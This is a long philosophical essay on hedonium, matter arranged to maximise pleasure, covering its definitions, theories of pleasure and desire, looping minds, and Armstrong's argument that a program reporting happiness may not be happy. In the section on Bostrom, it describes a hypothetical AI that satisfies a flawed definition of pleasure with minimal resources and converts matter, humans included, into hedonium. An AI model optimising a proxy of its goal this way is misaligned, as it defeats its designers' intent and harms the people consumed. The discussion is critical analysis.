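# Hedonium and the problem of specifying a maximally happy mind

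## What hedonium is and where the idea came from

Hedonium, called "orgasmium" in older texts, is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from a given amount of resources. Nobody knows how to make it. The idea matters in ethics because, if pleasure is the only good thing and more of it is always better, the best use of matter seems to be to turn it into whatever yields the most pleasure.

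Descriptions of hedonium vary, but most of them boil down to a recipe of four steps, and each step leaves a question open.

1. Choose a happy state, ideally the happiest one possible. What makes a state of a brain or a computer a happy one at all?
2. Remove whatever that state does not need. How would anyone tell which parts it needs?
3. Run what is left in a loop. Is a perfect moment still worth having the millionth time?
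4. Copy the loop into all the matter available. Do a billion identical copies hold a billion times the happiness of one?

### Three definitions

The *Hedonium* entry on the wiki of the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, credits the word to Carl Shulman, a writer on the long-term future. Shulman defined it in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium. He was asking how people who judge outcomes only by pleasure and pain should value a future in which a civilisation settles the galaxy. He points out that life as we know it produces pleasure and pain at a very low density. The Sun puts out many times more energy than goes into life on Earth, and very efficient computers could run emulations of animal nervous systems using far less energy than biology does. A designer could then streamline the conscious programs until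 they had only the features that maximise pleasure.

Shulman defines hedonium as computronium optimised for pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium as its counterpart for pain. The EA Forum's *Computronium* entry defines computronium as physical resources arranged to compute as well as possible. Shulman argues that if a civilisation devoted any significant share of its resources to hedonium or dolorium, all human and animal life on Earth would be negligible by comparison.

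Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, has its own definition.

| | What hedonium is | What is at its maximum | What has the pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | Computronium optimised for pleasure | Pleasure per unit of energy | "Conscious software programs" |
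| Bostrom | Matter in the best configuration for generating pleasurable experience | Pleasure from a given amount of resources | Digital minds, cut down to what pleasure requires |
| LessWrong | A "homogeneous substance with limited consciousness" | The level of bliss, at whatever cost | The substance itself |

The most intense pleasure may not give the most pleasure per joule. If mild contentment took a thousandth of the energy of ecstasy and gave a hundredth of the pleasure, it would yield ten times as much pleasure per joule. Shulman's hedonium would then consist of mildly contented minds, while LessWrong's would still consist of ecstatic ones, because its definition requires "supreme bliss".

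The definitions also differ over whether hedonium involves a mind. If hedonium were literally a homogeneous substance, every speck of it would be blissful. A running program is different, because cutting the computer in half may leave no program at all. So for Shulman and Bostrom, hedonium has a smallest working unit, which is something like a mind. LessWrong's "constant state" is also hard to reconcile with a loop, since a loop is a process that changes and then starts again.

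A wider term, utilitronium, covers matter arranged to produce the most of whatever a given theory counts as valuable. LessWrong's *Utilitronium* gives the example of a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that cares only about paperclips and whose utilitronium is therefore paperclips. An early commenter on the LessWrong wiki distinguished the term from orgasmium, which has to be sentient, while utilitronium does not. A draft of the utilitronium entry by LessWrong (2010) contributors had already described Shulman's hedonium, without using the name, as computronium simulating minds at the highest pleasure a mind can experience. Hedonium is uniform because the value it serves is simple. The finished entry notes that where values are complex, no homogeneous arrangement of matter will be the best one.

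### The views it rests on

Hedonism here means the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a being and only pain is bad in itself. Philosophers call this ethical hedonism to distinguish it from the psychological claim that only pleasure and pain motivate us, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* explains. Someone can reject the psychological claim and still want hedonium. Some hedonists think pleasure is a way of feeling, while others think it is an attitude towards what is happening. A hedonist writing about human life can leave that dispute unresolved, but anyone trying to build hedonium has to choose a view of pleasure in order to specify what to build.

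Total hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of pleasure minus pain, whoever has it. This gives a reason to copy a maximally happy mind, because each copy adds to the sum. A utilitarian who cared about average happiness would have no reason to make another mind once every existing one had reached the maximum.

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025), a paper on software agents with something like emotions, distinguishes it from arousal (how intense an emotional state is) and persistence (how long the state lasts). "Euphoria" and "orgasmium" both suggest high arousal, but a hedonist has no reason to prefer high arousal for its own sake, so if deep calm feels better than ecstasy, hedonium should be calm.

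Computationalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever the computation runs on. Shulman and Bostrom both rely on it when they start from computronium. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020) gives an example of a computational account of pleasure. In its model, processors put pieces of information on a shared stage, positive weights represent pleasure and negative ones pain, and a processor in ecstasy dominates the stage. If an account like this were true, a builder of hedonium would at least know what to aim for. Hedonium does not strictly require computationalism, though. If pleasure turned out to depend on the chemistry of living cells, hedonium would have to be some kind of tissue, and most of the easy techniques that make the idea so striking would no longer work.

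### Bostrom's list of savings

Bostrom describes those tricks most fully. He imagines an AI whose final goal is hedonism. It makes computronium and runs euphoric digital minds on it, then makes them more efficient by dropping every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't require and taking every computational shortcut that leaves the pleasure intact.

The AI might simulate only the reward circuitry, the part of a brain that registers things as rewarding, and omit memory, sensory perception, language and executive function (roughly, planning and self-control). Such a mind could not recall the previous minute, see anything, or describe the state it was in. The AI might also simulate at a coarse grain, reproducing what larger parts of the brain do while skipping the neuronal processes. It might store the results of repeated computations in a lookup table instead of recomputing them. And it might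 let many minds share most of what philosophers call their supervenience base, the underlying machinery that fixes what a mind is like, so that the mind cannot differ unless the base does.

The last two savings go much further when combined with the rest of the recipe. Bostrom writes only of "commonly repeated" computations, but every computation in a loop is repeated, so an AI that kept applying this saving could end up replacing the whole mind with a recording. He writes of minds that share most of their machinery, but identical minds could share all of it, which would leave one machine that supposedly houses a billion people. It is hard to say at what point the pleasure would stop, or whether it would.

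Bostrom's AI takes the shortcuts that do no harm to the pleasure, but it judges harm "according to its definition of pleasure". If that definition is slightly wrong, the AI will search for whatever meets it using the fewest resources, and the better it is at searching, the less reason there is to expect that what it finds will feel like anything. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong called a closely related worry the "semantic problem".

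### A Victorian forerunner

The wish to get the most pleasure out of a fixed stock of means is much older than computers. In 1877 the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth posed a problem that he called exact utilitarianism: given a certain quantity of stimulus and a certain set of sentient beings, find the distribution that produces the most pleasure. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reconstructs the model. A being that receives an amount of stimulus *y* has pleasure

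*k* × (*f*(*y*) − *f*(*β*)),

where *β* is the threshold below which it feels no pleasure, *k* is its capacity for pleasure, and *f* is a function that keeps rising but ever more slowly. The total is the sum over all the beings. It is greatest when a little extra stimulus would add the same amount of pleasure wherever it went, and that happens only if beings with a larger *k* receive more. If *f* is a logarithm, as in the law of sensation that Gustav Fechner proposed, each share is exactly proportional to capacity.

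Edgeworth tied a being's capacity for happiness to its place in the "order of evolution". He held that Mr. Pongo, a gorilla famous at the time, should not count for one, and he graded human beings in the same way. Baccini argues that this seemingly neutral mathematics served to justify existing hierarchies of race, sex and class.

Hedonium is roughly the solution to Edgeworth's problem when the designer can also choose the beings, which Edgeworth took as given. In a simple version, all the beings are of one type, with the same *k* and *β*, and the designer can make as many as the stimulus can supply. With the logarithm, pleasure per unit of stimulus peaks when each being gets *e* (about 2.7) times its threshold. Past that point, using more stimulus to start another copy adds more pleasure than giving it to the existing ones. This toy version therefore favours a great many moderately happy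 minds over a few extremely happy ones. The answer would be different if the designer could build minds without diminishing returns.

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth compared the distribution of means to sharing out fuel among engines of unequal efficiency so as to get the most energy from it, an idea close to Shulman's pleasure per joule. He also measured happiness by its intensity, its duration and the number of individuals who have it. The hedonium recipe increases all three, using the happiest state for intensity, the loop for time and the copies for number. Edgeworth hoped for a mechanics of society to stand beside the mechanics of the heavens, in which each soul might continually realise "the maximum energy of pleasure, the Divine love of the universe". His souls are still people, some isolated and some joined by sympathy, and he did not suggest replacing them with anything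 more efficient.

### Ideal and warning

*In Praise of Boredom* (2009), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, presents orgasmium as a bad outcome. Yudkowsky argues that people value a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake, and that other intelligent beings might not. Aliens without this preference might play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game forever, or "just collapse themselves into orgasmium". One reader replied that they saw no reason not to do so, at least once more pressing duties, such as preventing suffering elsewhere, had been met.

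People still disagree about this. *Hedonium is AI alignment*, a LessWrong post, takes the reader's side. It compares a life with many of the markers of fulfilment to that of a person who stares at a chair in complete bliss, and who therefore has "fulfillment itself, nearly by definition". It then compares an ordinary, fairly happy middle-class life to a whole life of the greatest possible bliss, simulated by one unit in a universe full of them. The argument relies heavily on that definition of fulfilment. Yudkowsky could accept that the person is in bliss but deny that this amounts to fulfilment, because he thinks novelty is part of what people want and the bliss contains none.

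The philosopher David Pearce uses the idea to argue against classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. In *Social Media Pre-2014* (2013), a collection of his posts, he argues that their ethic requires them to convert all matter into utilitronium. This is usually called a "utilitronium shockwave", because the conversion would spread at close to the speed of light. The raw material would include every human being and every other animal. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) presents the shockwave as a "disguised implication" of a doctrine that its founders meant for legislators. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, for whom the duty is to end suffering, and he writes on HedWeb that his own view would not oblige a superintelligence to obliterate a blissful civilisation. A classical utilitarian can accept the shockwave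 and say that we should get over our discomfort, so Pearce's argument has force only for those who find the result harder to believe than the premises.

Yudkowsky and Pearce both accept, at least for the sake of argument, that hedonium would be as happy as its supporters claim. Bostrom's qualification about definitions raises a separate doubt, which should trouble those supporters most, because a universe full of matter that only met a faulty definition of pleasure would be worthless by their own standards.

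*Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, a post on the EA Forum, takes a more modest position than either camp. Its author holds that pain and pleasure are nothing more than certain states of a material system, and concludes that nothing in principle prevents us from making hedonium and that what remains is "just detailed empirical work". The author would make some, other things being equal, but would not fill the universe with it. This limit answers Pearce's objection but not Bostrom's doubt, which applies to any amount of hedonium.

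## What makes a state pleasant, and what a wish for it to repeat adds

In the first step of the recipe, the builder's choice of happy state depends on what makes an experience pleasant. On felt-quality theories, an experience is pleasant because of how it feels. On attitude theories, it is pleasant because its subject (the being that has it) takes some attitude towards it, such as wanting or liking it. In ordinary life, the same experiences usually count as pleasant on both kinds of theory, since people mostly want the experiences that feel good. The choice of theory matters more when a builder starts removing parts of a mind to save energy. A builder who accepts a felt-quality theory would keep the feeling and discard the wanting, while one who accepts an attitude theory would keep the wanting and direct it at any sensation, and each would consider the other's creation worthless.

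### Reproducing a feeling

The simplest felt-quality theory is that there is one feeling of pleasure, which food, music and good news all cause. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a paper on whether AI systems could have lives that go well or badly, describes a version by the philosopher Ben Bramble, in which the feeling permeates an experience in tiny, scattered bits that are easy to miss. Hedonium would then be this feeling packed as densely as possible, and music would only be an inefficient way of causing it.

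Other felt-quality theorists speak of a "hedonic tone". Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to loudness, which every sound has to some degree although there is no separate sound of loudness. *On pleasure, emotion, and striving* (Duncker, 1941) similarly describes how saturated an experience is with pleasantness. If they are right, pleasantness cannot occur on its own. The builder would need some experience that has the tone, and would look for the simplest one that could have it at full strength.

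Both versions face the heterogeneity problem, which Buscicchi and van der Deijl (2023) set out in *Clearing our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism*: if felt-quality theories are true, all pleasures share a felt quality, but pleasures don't all share one, so the theories are false. The second premise rests on introspection. Derek Parfit listed the pleasures of satisfying an intense thirst, solving an intellectual problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and could find no distinctive quality that they had in common. Feldman argues in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert* that if the only good thing is a uniform sensation of pleasure, and no such sensation exists, then "nothing intrinsically good has ever happened".

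Bramble replies that people can be badly wrong about their own experience, so failing to find the common feeling is weak evidence that it isn't there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) suggests why the search might fail. Demanding tasks seem to turn down the resting brain activity that may represent how a person feels, and looking hard for one's own pleasure may be such a task. This also helps answer an objection by William Alston, quoted in Sobel's *Varieties of Hedonism* (2002). Intense sensations tend to take over our attention, so a pianist who enjoyed playing more should find it harder to concentrate, but in fact it gets easier. If pleasure normally directs attention to whatever we are enjoying, however, we have no reason to expect it to distract us as a toothache does.

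Defenders of hedonic tone concede that pleasures share no single sensation, but say that they all "feel good". Sobel objects that this broader account gives up the one sensation that was supposed to put all pleasures on a common scale. The comparison with loudness seems a fair answer, since a drum and a flute can be equally loud even though they sound very different.

These replies may save the theories, but they don't help a builder much. If people can't pick out the feeling even while they are having it, a builder will find it hard to copy on purpose, and even harder to know that the copy succeeded.

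### Reproducing an attitude

Attitude theorists accept that pleasures differ in how they feel. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, holds roughly that a sensation is a pleasure if its subject wants to be feeling it. The pressure of a massage and the smell of fresh bread then need nothing in common except that somebody wants them. The theory also explains why pleasure and pain are opposites. Wanting something is the opposite of wanting it not to be so, but it is hard to see how two feelings could be opposites. Middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo, for example, are merely different. Anyone who means to subtract pain from pleasure, or to treat dolorium as the counterpart of hedonium, needs to explain this opposition.

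On Heathwood's full definition, a sensation is a pleasure at time *t* if and only if its subject has, *at t*, an *intrinsic*, *de re* desire for it to be occurring at *t*. Each qualification deals with a counterexample.

- *Intrinsically* means for its own sake. Someone who cleans a wound with alcohol may want the sting, because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting is still painful.
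- The desire has to be there *at t*, along with the sensation. An adult may long for a sugary cereal they loved as a child, and find on tasting it that it is far too sweet.
- *De re* means that the desire is about that very sensation, with which the subject is directly acquainted. Otherwise a person who was smelling roses without realising it, and wishing they could smell roses, would count as getting pleasure.

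The definition allows any sensation. Feldman imagines a researcher who makes himself dizzy to study dizziness and gradually comes to want the feeling for its own sake, though it may still be unpleasant. Heathwood answers that a person who really wanted dizziness for its own sake would find it pleasant, strange as that sounds, just as Heathwood himself enjoys a vindaloo that his mother finds painful. If that is right, hedonium is much easier to make, because the builder can take whichever sensation requires the fewest resources and pair it with the strongest possible desire for it.

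Many people will feel that this is cheating. I suspect they would say that we want pleasant sensations because they are pleasant, while on a desire theory they are pleasant because we want them.

Heathwood admits that the first answer is more intuitive, but thinks it is worth giving up for a theory that unifies so many different pleasures. Giving it up matters little in ordinary life, because nobody installs wants in other people, but a builder of hedonium would be doing that.

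In Feldman's own theory, pleasure is an attitude comparable to belief and requires no sensation. A person has it when they are pleased that something is the case. Heathwood accepts that this kind of pleasure also exists, and reports being pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series while having no pleasant sensations. On Feldman's theory, hedonium would need a thought and a mind able to be pleased about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this requires powers of representation that infants and animals may lack. The same requirement would increase the resources needed to build hedonium, since a builder could not leave out the parts of the mind that represent facts.

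Timothy Schroeder holds that pleasure is the representation of an increase in net desire satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups this with Plato's view that pleasure is the awareness of returning from a deficiency to a healthy state. Plato concluded that a perfect, divine life would contain no pleasure, because nothing in it could improve. By this reasoning, a constant peak of happiness would be impossible. A mind running in a loop might still keep feeling pleasure if it got worse and recovered on every pass or, more simply, if it always represented its desire satisfaction as increasing, even when it wasn't.

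*Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, treats pleasure as a representation of adaptive value and allows that it can be unconscious, as when the gut signals to the lower parts of the brain that sugar and fat have arrived. Someone building hedonium could therefore reproduce such pleasure perfectly without anyone feeling anything.

### From wanting more to wanting this

A loop's whole content could be "I am happy, and I want this moment to repeat". Wanting the moment to repeat seems a natural part of being happy, and several philosophers have defined pleasure in nearly those terms. Herbert Spencer called pleasure "a feeling which we seek to bring into consciousness and retain there", and Alexander Bain identified pleasure and pain with motive power.

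In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick first concedes that pleasure stimulates the will to sustain it, but later takes much of this back. A person in a warm bath isn't striving for anything, though they may be latently ready to resist being moved. A temperate eater's impulse to prolong a meal usually stops before the pleasure does. Exciting pleasures move the will more than their intensity warrants, and tickling makes people struggle to get away even when it is hardly painful. The strength of the wish is therefore a poor measure of the pleasure, and someone building a happy mind by strengthening the wish might produce a lot of excitement but little pleasure.

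Sidgwick finally defines pleasure as feeling that the subject, at the time of feeling it, apprehends as desirable "when considered merely as feeling". Shaver (2016), in *Sidgwick on Pleasure*, argues that this means the feeling *appears* desirable, not that the subject desires it. An appearance can persist even when the subject judges it to be an illusion, so a Stoic can notice that a pleasure seems worth having and still deny that it is. Hedonium that fits Sidgwick's definition would need a mind to which its own state seemed worth having, but that mind needn't wish for anything to happen next.

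In 1979, Richard Brandt again linked pleasantness to a wish for the experience to continue. In a passage that Heathwood quotes, Brandt says that for an experience to be pleasant is "for it to make the person ...". Sobel reports a slightly different wording from a few pages later, on which pleasure is whatever makes the continuation of the experience intrinsically more wanted. On the first wording, being pleasant consists in producing the wish, whereas on the second, pleasure causes the wish, which makes the wish evidence of pleasure.

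David Perry had already described a counterexample to the first wording. Someone passing a garden may enjoy the scent of the flowers without any inclination to linger or come back. Heathwood accepts the example, so he replaces Brandt's wish about the future with a desire about the present. But Aquinas thought it impossible to want what one already has, and L. W. Sumner holds that desires are always about the future. Heathwood responds with the example of a miser whose dirty car is standing in the rain. Asked if he would prefer it in the garage, the miser says he wants it right where it is because the rain will wash it for free, and this seems a correct use of "want".

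On Heathwood's theory, the wish to repeat is a separate desire that often accompanies pleasure but isn't part of it. The wish doesn't quite fit Brandt's theory either, because wanting a state to repeat is different from wanting it to continue. A listener who wants a tune to continue wants to hear the next bar, not the same bar again. The two wishes coincide only if the state never changes.

### Four versions of the loop

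The theories give different verdicts depending on what the builder leaves in.

| What the loop contains | Felt-quality theories | Brandt's first wording | Heathwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blissful feeling and no wish | Pleasant | Not pleasant | Not pleasant |
| A wish to repeat and no blissful feeling | Not pleasant | Pleasant if some experience in the loop makes the subject want it to continue | Pleasant if the subject also wants some present sensation for its own sake |
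| Both | Pleasant, because of the feeling | Pleasant on the same condition | Pleasant on the same condition |
| A wish about nothing but itself | Not pleasant | Not pleasant, unless having the wish is an experience | Not pleasant, unless having the wish is a sensation |

Humans may already experience bliss without a wish. Buscicchi and van der Deijl imagine Emily, who has been feeling down but wakes one Saturday in a cheerful mood about nothing in particular. An attitude theorist can say that her mood is about everything in general, or that the mood is itself a feeling she wants to have. Buscicchi and van der Deijl think such answers fail for meditators who report bliss in states that otherwise seem to have no content. It is hard to see what such a person could want. But meditators give these reports afterwards, and they could easily forget a faint wish for the state to continue. If the reports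 are accurate, though, Brandt and Heathwood would have to say that the human state most like hedonium isn't pleasant.

A wish without bliss is easier to imagine. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite two examples. Warren Quinn describes a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. Parfit describes a harmless addictive drug, injected every morning, that causes neither pleasure nor pain. The addict gets the drug they want each day but seems no better off. Experiments that separate wanting from liking in the brain also suggest that wanting can occur without pleasure. Heathwood's later work distinguishes being disposed to do something from being genuinely attracted to it, and counts only genuine attraction towards welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the difference might be whether a disposition comes from reasoning towards one's basic goals. If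 so, a loop with no reasoning in it could have compulsions but no genuine attractions, however strongly it tended to restart itself.

A felt-quality theorist can delete the wish from a loop that has both the feeling and the wish, which saves some energy. Heathwood can delete it too, as long as the desire for the present sensation stays. The wish may even interfere with some pleasures. Sidgwick observed that people enjoy a game or a piece of research most keenly only while they are absorbed in some other aim, such as winning or finding something out. A person whose attention stays on their own enjoyment never quite catches "the full spirit of the chase". This hardly affects passive pleasures of the senses. A mind that thinks only about its own happiness, and about having more of it, might therefore be able to enjoy a warm bath but not a close game of tennis. The builder would have to include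 a desire to win for the loop to contain the pleasure of tennis.

The remaining case is a wish that is only about itself. "May this wish come true" is empty, because it comes true if it comes true, and no event could settle whether it had. "May this wish occur again" has content, since running the loop again fulfils it. But Brandt and Heathwood both start with an experience and add a want, and this case has no experience unless having the wish feels like something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar medieval debate. Some scholastic philosophers held that pleasure could involve a second act of loving whose object was the first, and one thought that the first act might include the second. Even so, the first act was a love of something else, which the mind had accepted as good in itself. Without that other object, the attitude of approval has nothing to approve of.

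### A repeat that nobody remembers

Suppose the loop runs a hundred times and each pass begins with no trace of the one before. In the plainest sense, a wish comes true when the thing wished for happens, whether or not anyone notices. The wish in each pass is then fulfilled by the next pass, except in the hundredth, which has no successor. The count would be the same if each pass included memories of the earlier ones.

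Whether the wish comes true makes no difference to the feeling either. The hundredth pass is exactly like the others, so its subject feels no disappointment, even though no repeat follows. Nor does the second pass feel any better because it fulfills a wish made in the first. A hedonist therefore has no reason to count the ninety-nine fulfilled wishes as an additional good. A desire satisfactionist, for whom a life goes well to the extent that its subject gets what it wants, might count them, though it is not obvious who benefits, since the moment containing each wish is over by the time the wish comes true, and the new moment contains a wish for yet another repeat.

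Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* brings the two views closer by treating pleasure as the *subjective* satisfaction of desire. In the definition Buscicchi and van der Deijl quote from it, a person is pleased that something is so if they desire it for its own sake and believe that it is so. Without memory, the subject of the loop can't learn that the moment is repeating, but the builder could make each pass include the belief that it has happened before. That belief would be false on the first pass and true on every later one, and the subject would be equally pleased each time. If what matters is being pleased that the moment repeats, the first pass already provides that, so the moment doesn't need to repeat.

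The phrase "this moment" is also ambiguous. If it means this particular event, the wish can never come true, because a repetition is a different event, however similar. If it means a moment of this kind, a copy running at the same time on another computer might satisfy the wish just as well, unless the mind also wishes for the *same* subject to experience it. A mind with no memory and no conception of itself would have difficulty forming that wish.

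### Which theories would let a machine have pleasure

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the theories of pleasure to language agents, which are programs that combine a large language model with files recording observations, plans and goals in ordinary sentences. Their main example is a simulated town from 2023, in which one agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the neighbours and asked what they would like to do. They argue that most theories of desire imply that such an agent has desires.

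Pleasure is harder to attribute to an agent built on a language model. If pleasure is a distinctive feeling or a hedonic tone, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see little reason to think that the agent's representations have the right structure for it. Their judgement covers one type of program and leaves open whether some other machine could have the feeling. Desire theories of pleasure are easier to satisfy, but they still need an experience for the desire to be about. One proposal is that the agent has a pleasant experience when it represents the world as a certain way and wants to have that representation. On Schroeder's theory, the agent would have to represent a rise in its net desire satisfaction. A programmer might arrange this with a small change, by asking the language model after each action how far the action had advanced the agent's goals. Even an agent with no sensations might still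 be pleased *that* something was so, which is enough for some hedonists.

A builder who accepted the most permissive of these theories could make hedonium with very few resources. In the agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, the best candidate for a desire is a sentence, stored in a file, that begins "You desire that". A builder could easily add "this moment repeats". But the sentence about the Valentine's Day party counts as a desire because the rest of the program uses it to make plans and invite guests. If a builder removed the planning to save energy, the remaining sentence might no longer be a desire.

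## Why a program that reports happiness may not be happy

A stored sentence about being happy may mean nothing if the rest of the program doesn't use it. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, argues that the simplest designs for hedonium would contain the word for happiness without any happiness. He thinks a program whose symbols referred to happiness would have to be much larger and more varied than people usually imagine.

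The argument depends on the difference between syntax, the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics, what the symbols mean. A computer can work by syntax alone. For example, it can alphabetize a list of names even if nothing in it connects the names to people. Armstrong starts from the philosopher John Searle's claim that no amount of such rule-following is enough for meaning.

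### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines sitting in a locked room with a lot of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. When Chinese characters come in, he uses the rules to work out which characters to hand back, recognising them only by their shapes. The people outside call what they send in "questions" and what he sends back "answers", but he doesn't know this.

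Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, and the question is whether he ate it. With good enough rules, Searle could answer in Chinese as well as a native speaker without knowing that the story was about a hamburger. A computer that follows the same rules has nothing he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

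One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that he is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and still wouldn't understand a word. This answer is weaker when applied to feelings. A clerk who worked through a program for bliss by hand might be bored, but that wouldn't settle whether the program had produced bliss in another mind.

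Lee (2002), in *Searle*, quotes a later book in which Searle extends his claim from thinking to consciousness, feelings and emotions, all of which he says involve "more than a syntax". If he is right, running a particular program is never enough to make something hedonium. Even simulating a blissful brain neuron by neuron would not be enough. Searle imagines a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He allows that an artificial machine could have a mind if it duplicated the brain's causal powers. A builder of hedonium who agreed with him would have to find out which physical processes produce happiness and reproduce those.

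Armstrong keeps Searle's premise but rejects his emphasis on biology. Armstrong's own view is closer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* calls the robot reply. On this view, if the computer were in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbols might get their meaning from their causal connections with the world. Searle objects that the camera's signals would reach him in the room as more symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that a man sitting in a robot's head provides the wrong kind of connection, which doesn't show that every kind would fail.

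In the comments on his post, Armstrong says he would conclude that the Chinese Room's symbols had meaning if the room moved around in the world, and predicted and handled things as well as a human does. A room that contained only an encyclopaedia, if given legs, would fall over at every step while producing sentences about how easy it is to walk.

Philosophers use the term *grounding* for whatever connects a symbol inside a system to the thing it stands for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) traces the grounding problem to Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how a system that knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, since each definition would only lead to more characters. Harnad's problem is narrower than Searle's because it concerns only AI that works with explicit symbols. Harnad thought combining such symbols with neural networks could solve it.

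### Four Napoleons

Armstrong compares four processes that have the same syntax. Each goes through the thoughts that Napoleon had during a day at Waterloo.

| What does the thinking | What the thoughts correspond to |
|---|---|
| Napoleon's own brain | The battle |
| A machine | The battle |
| A virtual Napoleon | A virtual battle |
| A Boltzmann brain | Nothing around it |

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms when randomly moving matter happens to fall into the right arrangement. In Armstrong's example, one forms from the radiation of a black hole and, purely by coincidence, has Napoleon's thoughts.

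Armstrong says Searle would draw the line after the first process, because Searle thinks organic minds are special. Armstrong draws it after the third. The first three Napoleons can predict roughly what will happen if they give an order, and they find out whether they were right. The Boltzmann brain's predictions about its surroundings are wrong or meaningless, and something it didn't foresee at all will almost certainly destroy it soon. Armstrong calls it "literally insane". We say it is thinking about Waterloo only because we know about Napoleon. If he had never lived, we might have no idea what it was thinking about.

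Searle might not put the Boltzmann brain last, though. Unlike the machine, a Boltzmann brain made of real neurons would have the kind of biological structure that he thinks produces understanding.

Several readers defended the Boltzmann brain. One pointed out that it could match Napoleon's thoughts for a whole day only if it started in the same state and, by a further coincidence, received the same sensory data. It would then reason correctly from its data and correctly predict what data came next, much as mathematicians reason correctly about perfect circles, which don't exist. Another reader answered that mathematicians choose such idealisations because they help us think about real, slightly uneven circles.

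A third reader argued that the brain is thinking about its own world, in which the battle is taking place, and that from its point of view we are the ones who are mistaken. Armstrong replied that he wasn't sure the two positions were symmetrical in practice, because the real Stuart Armstrong lives in a lasting world with other people, while a Boltzmann Stuart's world soon ends and the other people in it are imaginary. This difference is a good reason to rely on the real Stuart's decisions, but we can't infer from it whether the Boltzmann Stuart thinks or feels anything while he lasts.

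Armstrong has support on the narrower question of meaning. *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)* argues that a Boltzmann brain in the same state as someone with beliefs about Barack Obama could not have those beliefs, because nothing connects it causally to Obama. *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* (Elga 2024) defines Boltzmann brains as conscious, and discusses cosmological theories on which most of the beings who share your present experience and apparent memories are Boltzmann brains. The two positions are compatible, because a brain might have no beliefs about Obama and still feel exactly as you do when you think of him.

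To a hedonist, only the feeling matters. If chance produced a copy of the happiest person's brain at their happiest moment, the copy might be wrong about everything around it and still be in bliss. To deny this, Armstrong would need to accept phenomenal externalism, the view that what a brain feels depends partly on its surroundings, so that two physically identical brains could differ in whether they are conscious at all. His examples support a weaker claim, that what a brain's states mean depends on its surroundings.

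One reader objected to the virtual Napoleon example. If virtual objects can ground symbols, the reader argued, a Chinese Room could run the virtual world inside itself, and its symbols would then have meaning without any contact with the outside. Armstrong replied that a perfect virtual reality, which its inhabitants could never leave or detect, might as well count as reality. That seems to accept the reader's point. It would also help someone building hedonium, because each unit could contain a small world of its own. It also means that forming by chance does not in itself disqualify a Boltzmann brain. If a larger accident produced both a virtual Napoleon and his virtual battle, the symbols would correspond to something for as long as the accident lasted.

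### What happens if two words swap meanings

The most naive hedonium Armstrong can think of is a short program with a variable called "My_happiness", which either rises forever or stays at some maximum, possibly an infinite one. The program also keeps repeating "I have ultimate happiness!"

Suppose English changed so that "happiness" meant suffering and "suffering" meant happiness. If the word "happiness" in its reports made a program happy, this change would turn a universe of maximally happy programs into one of maximal pain without altering any of the computers. But what a program feels, if it feels anything, doesn't depend on how English speakers define the words in its reports.

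We can make the same point by editing the program. If we replace "My_happiness" with "My_suffering" throughout, the computer will go through the same steps as before. Mathematicians call this kind of relabelling an isomorphism because it changes the symbols' names but keeps all the relations between them. Anyone who took the first program as evidence of happiness would have just as much reason to take the second as evidence of suffering.

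The name of a variable is no evidence for or against a program having feelings. If the words "pleasure" and "pain" swapped meanings tomorrow, people with toothache would still hurt, because their pain doesn't depend on the word. A program might likewise have feelings unrelated to the words it uses.

A definition that Armstrong gave in a later post, *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, makes the defect easier to locate. A variable *X* inside an agent is a symbol for a feature *x* of the world, within a set of environments *E*, if and only if knowing *X* allows one to predict *x* well within *E*. One suggested measure is mutual information,

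*I*(*X*; *x*) = *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* | *X*),

where *H*(*x*) is the uncertainty about *x* beforehand and *H*(*x* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains once *X* is known. If "My_happiness" always stays at its maximum, learning its value removes no uncertainty about anything, so the mutual information is zero for every *x*. If it goes up by one on each pass, it predicts how many passes there have been. That makes it a clock.

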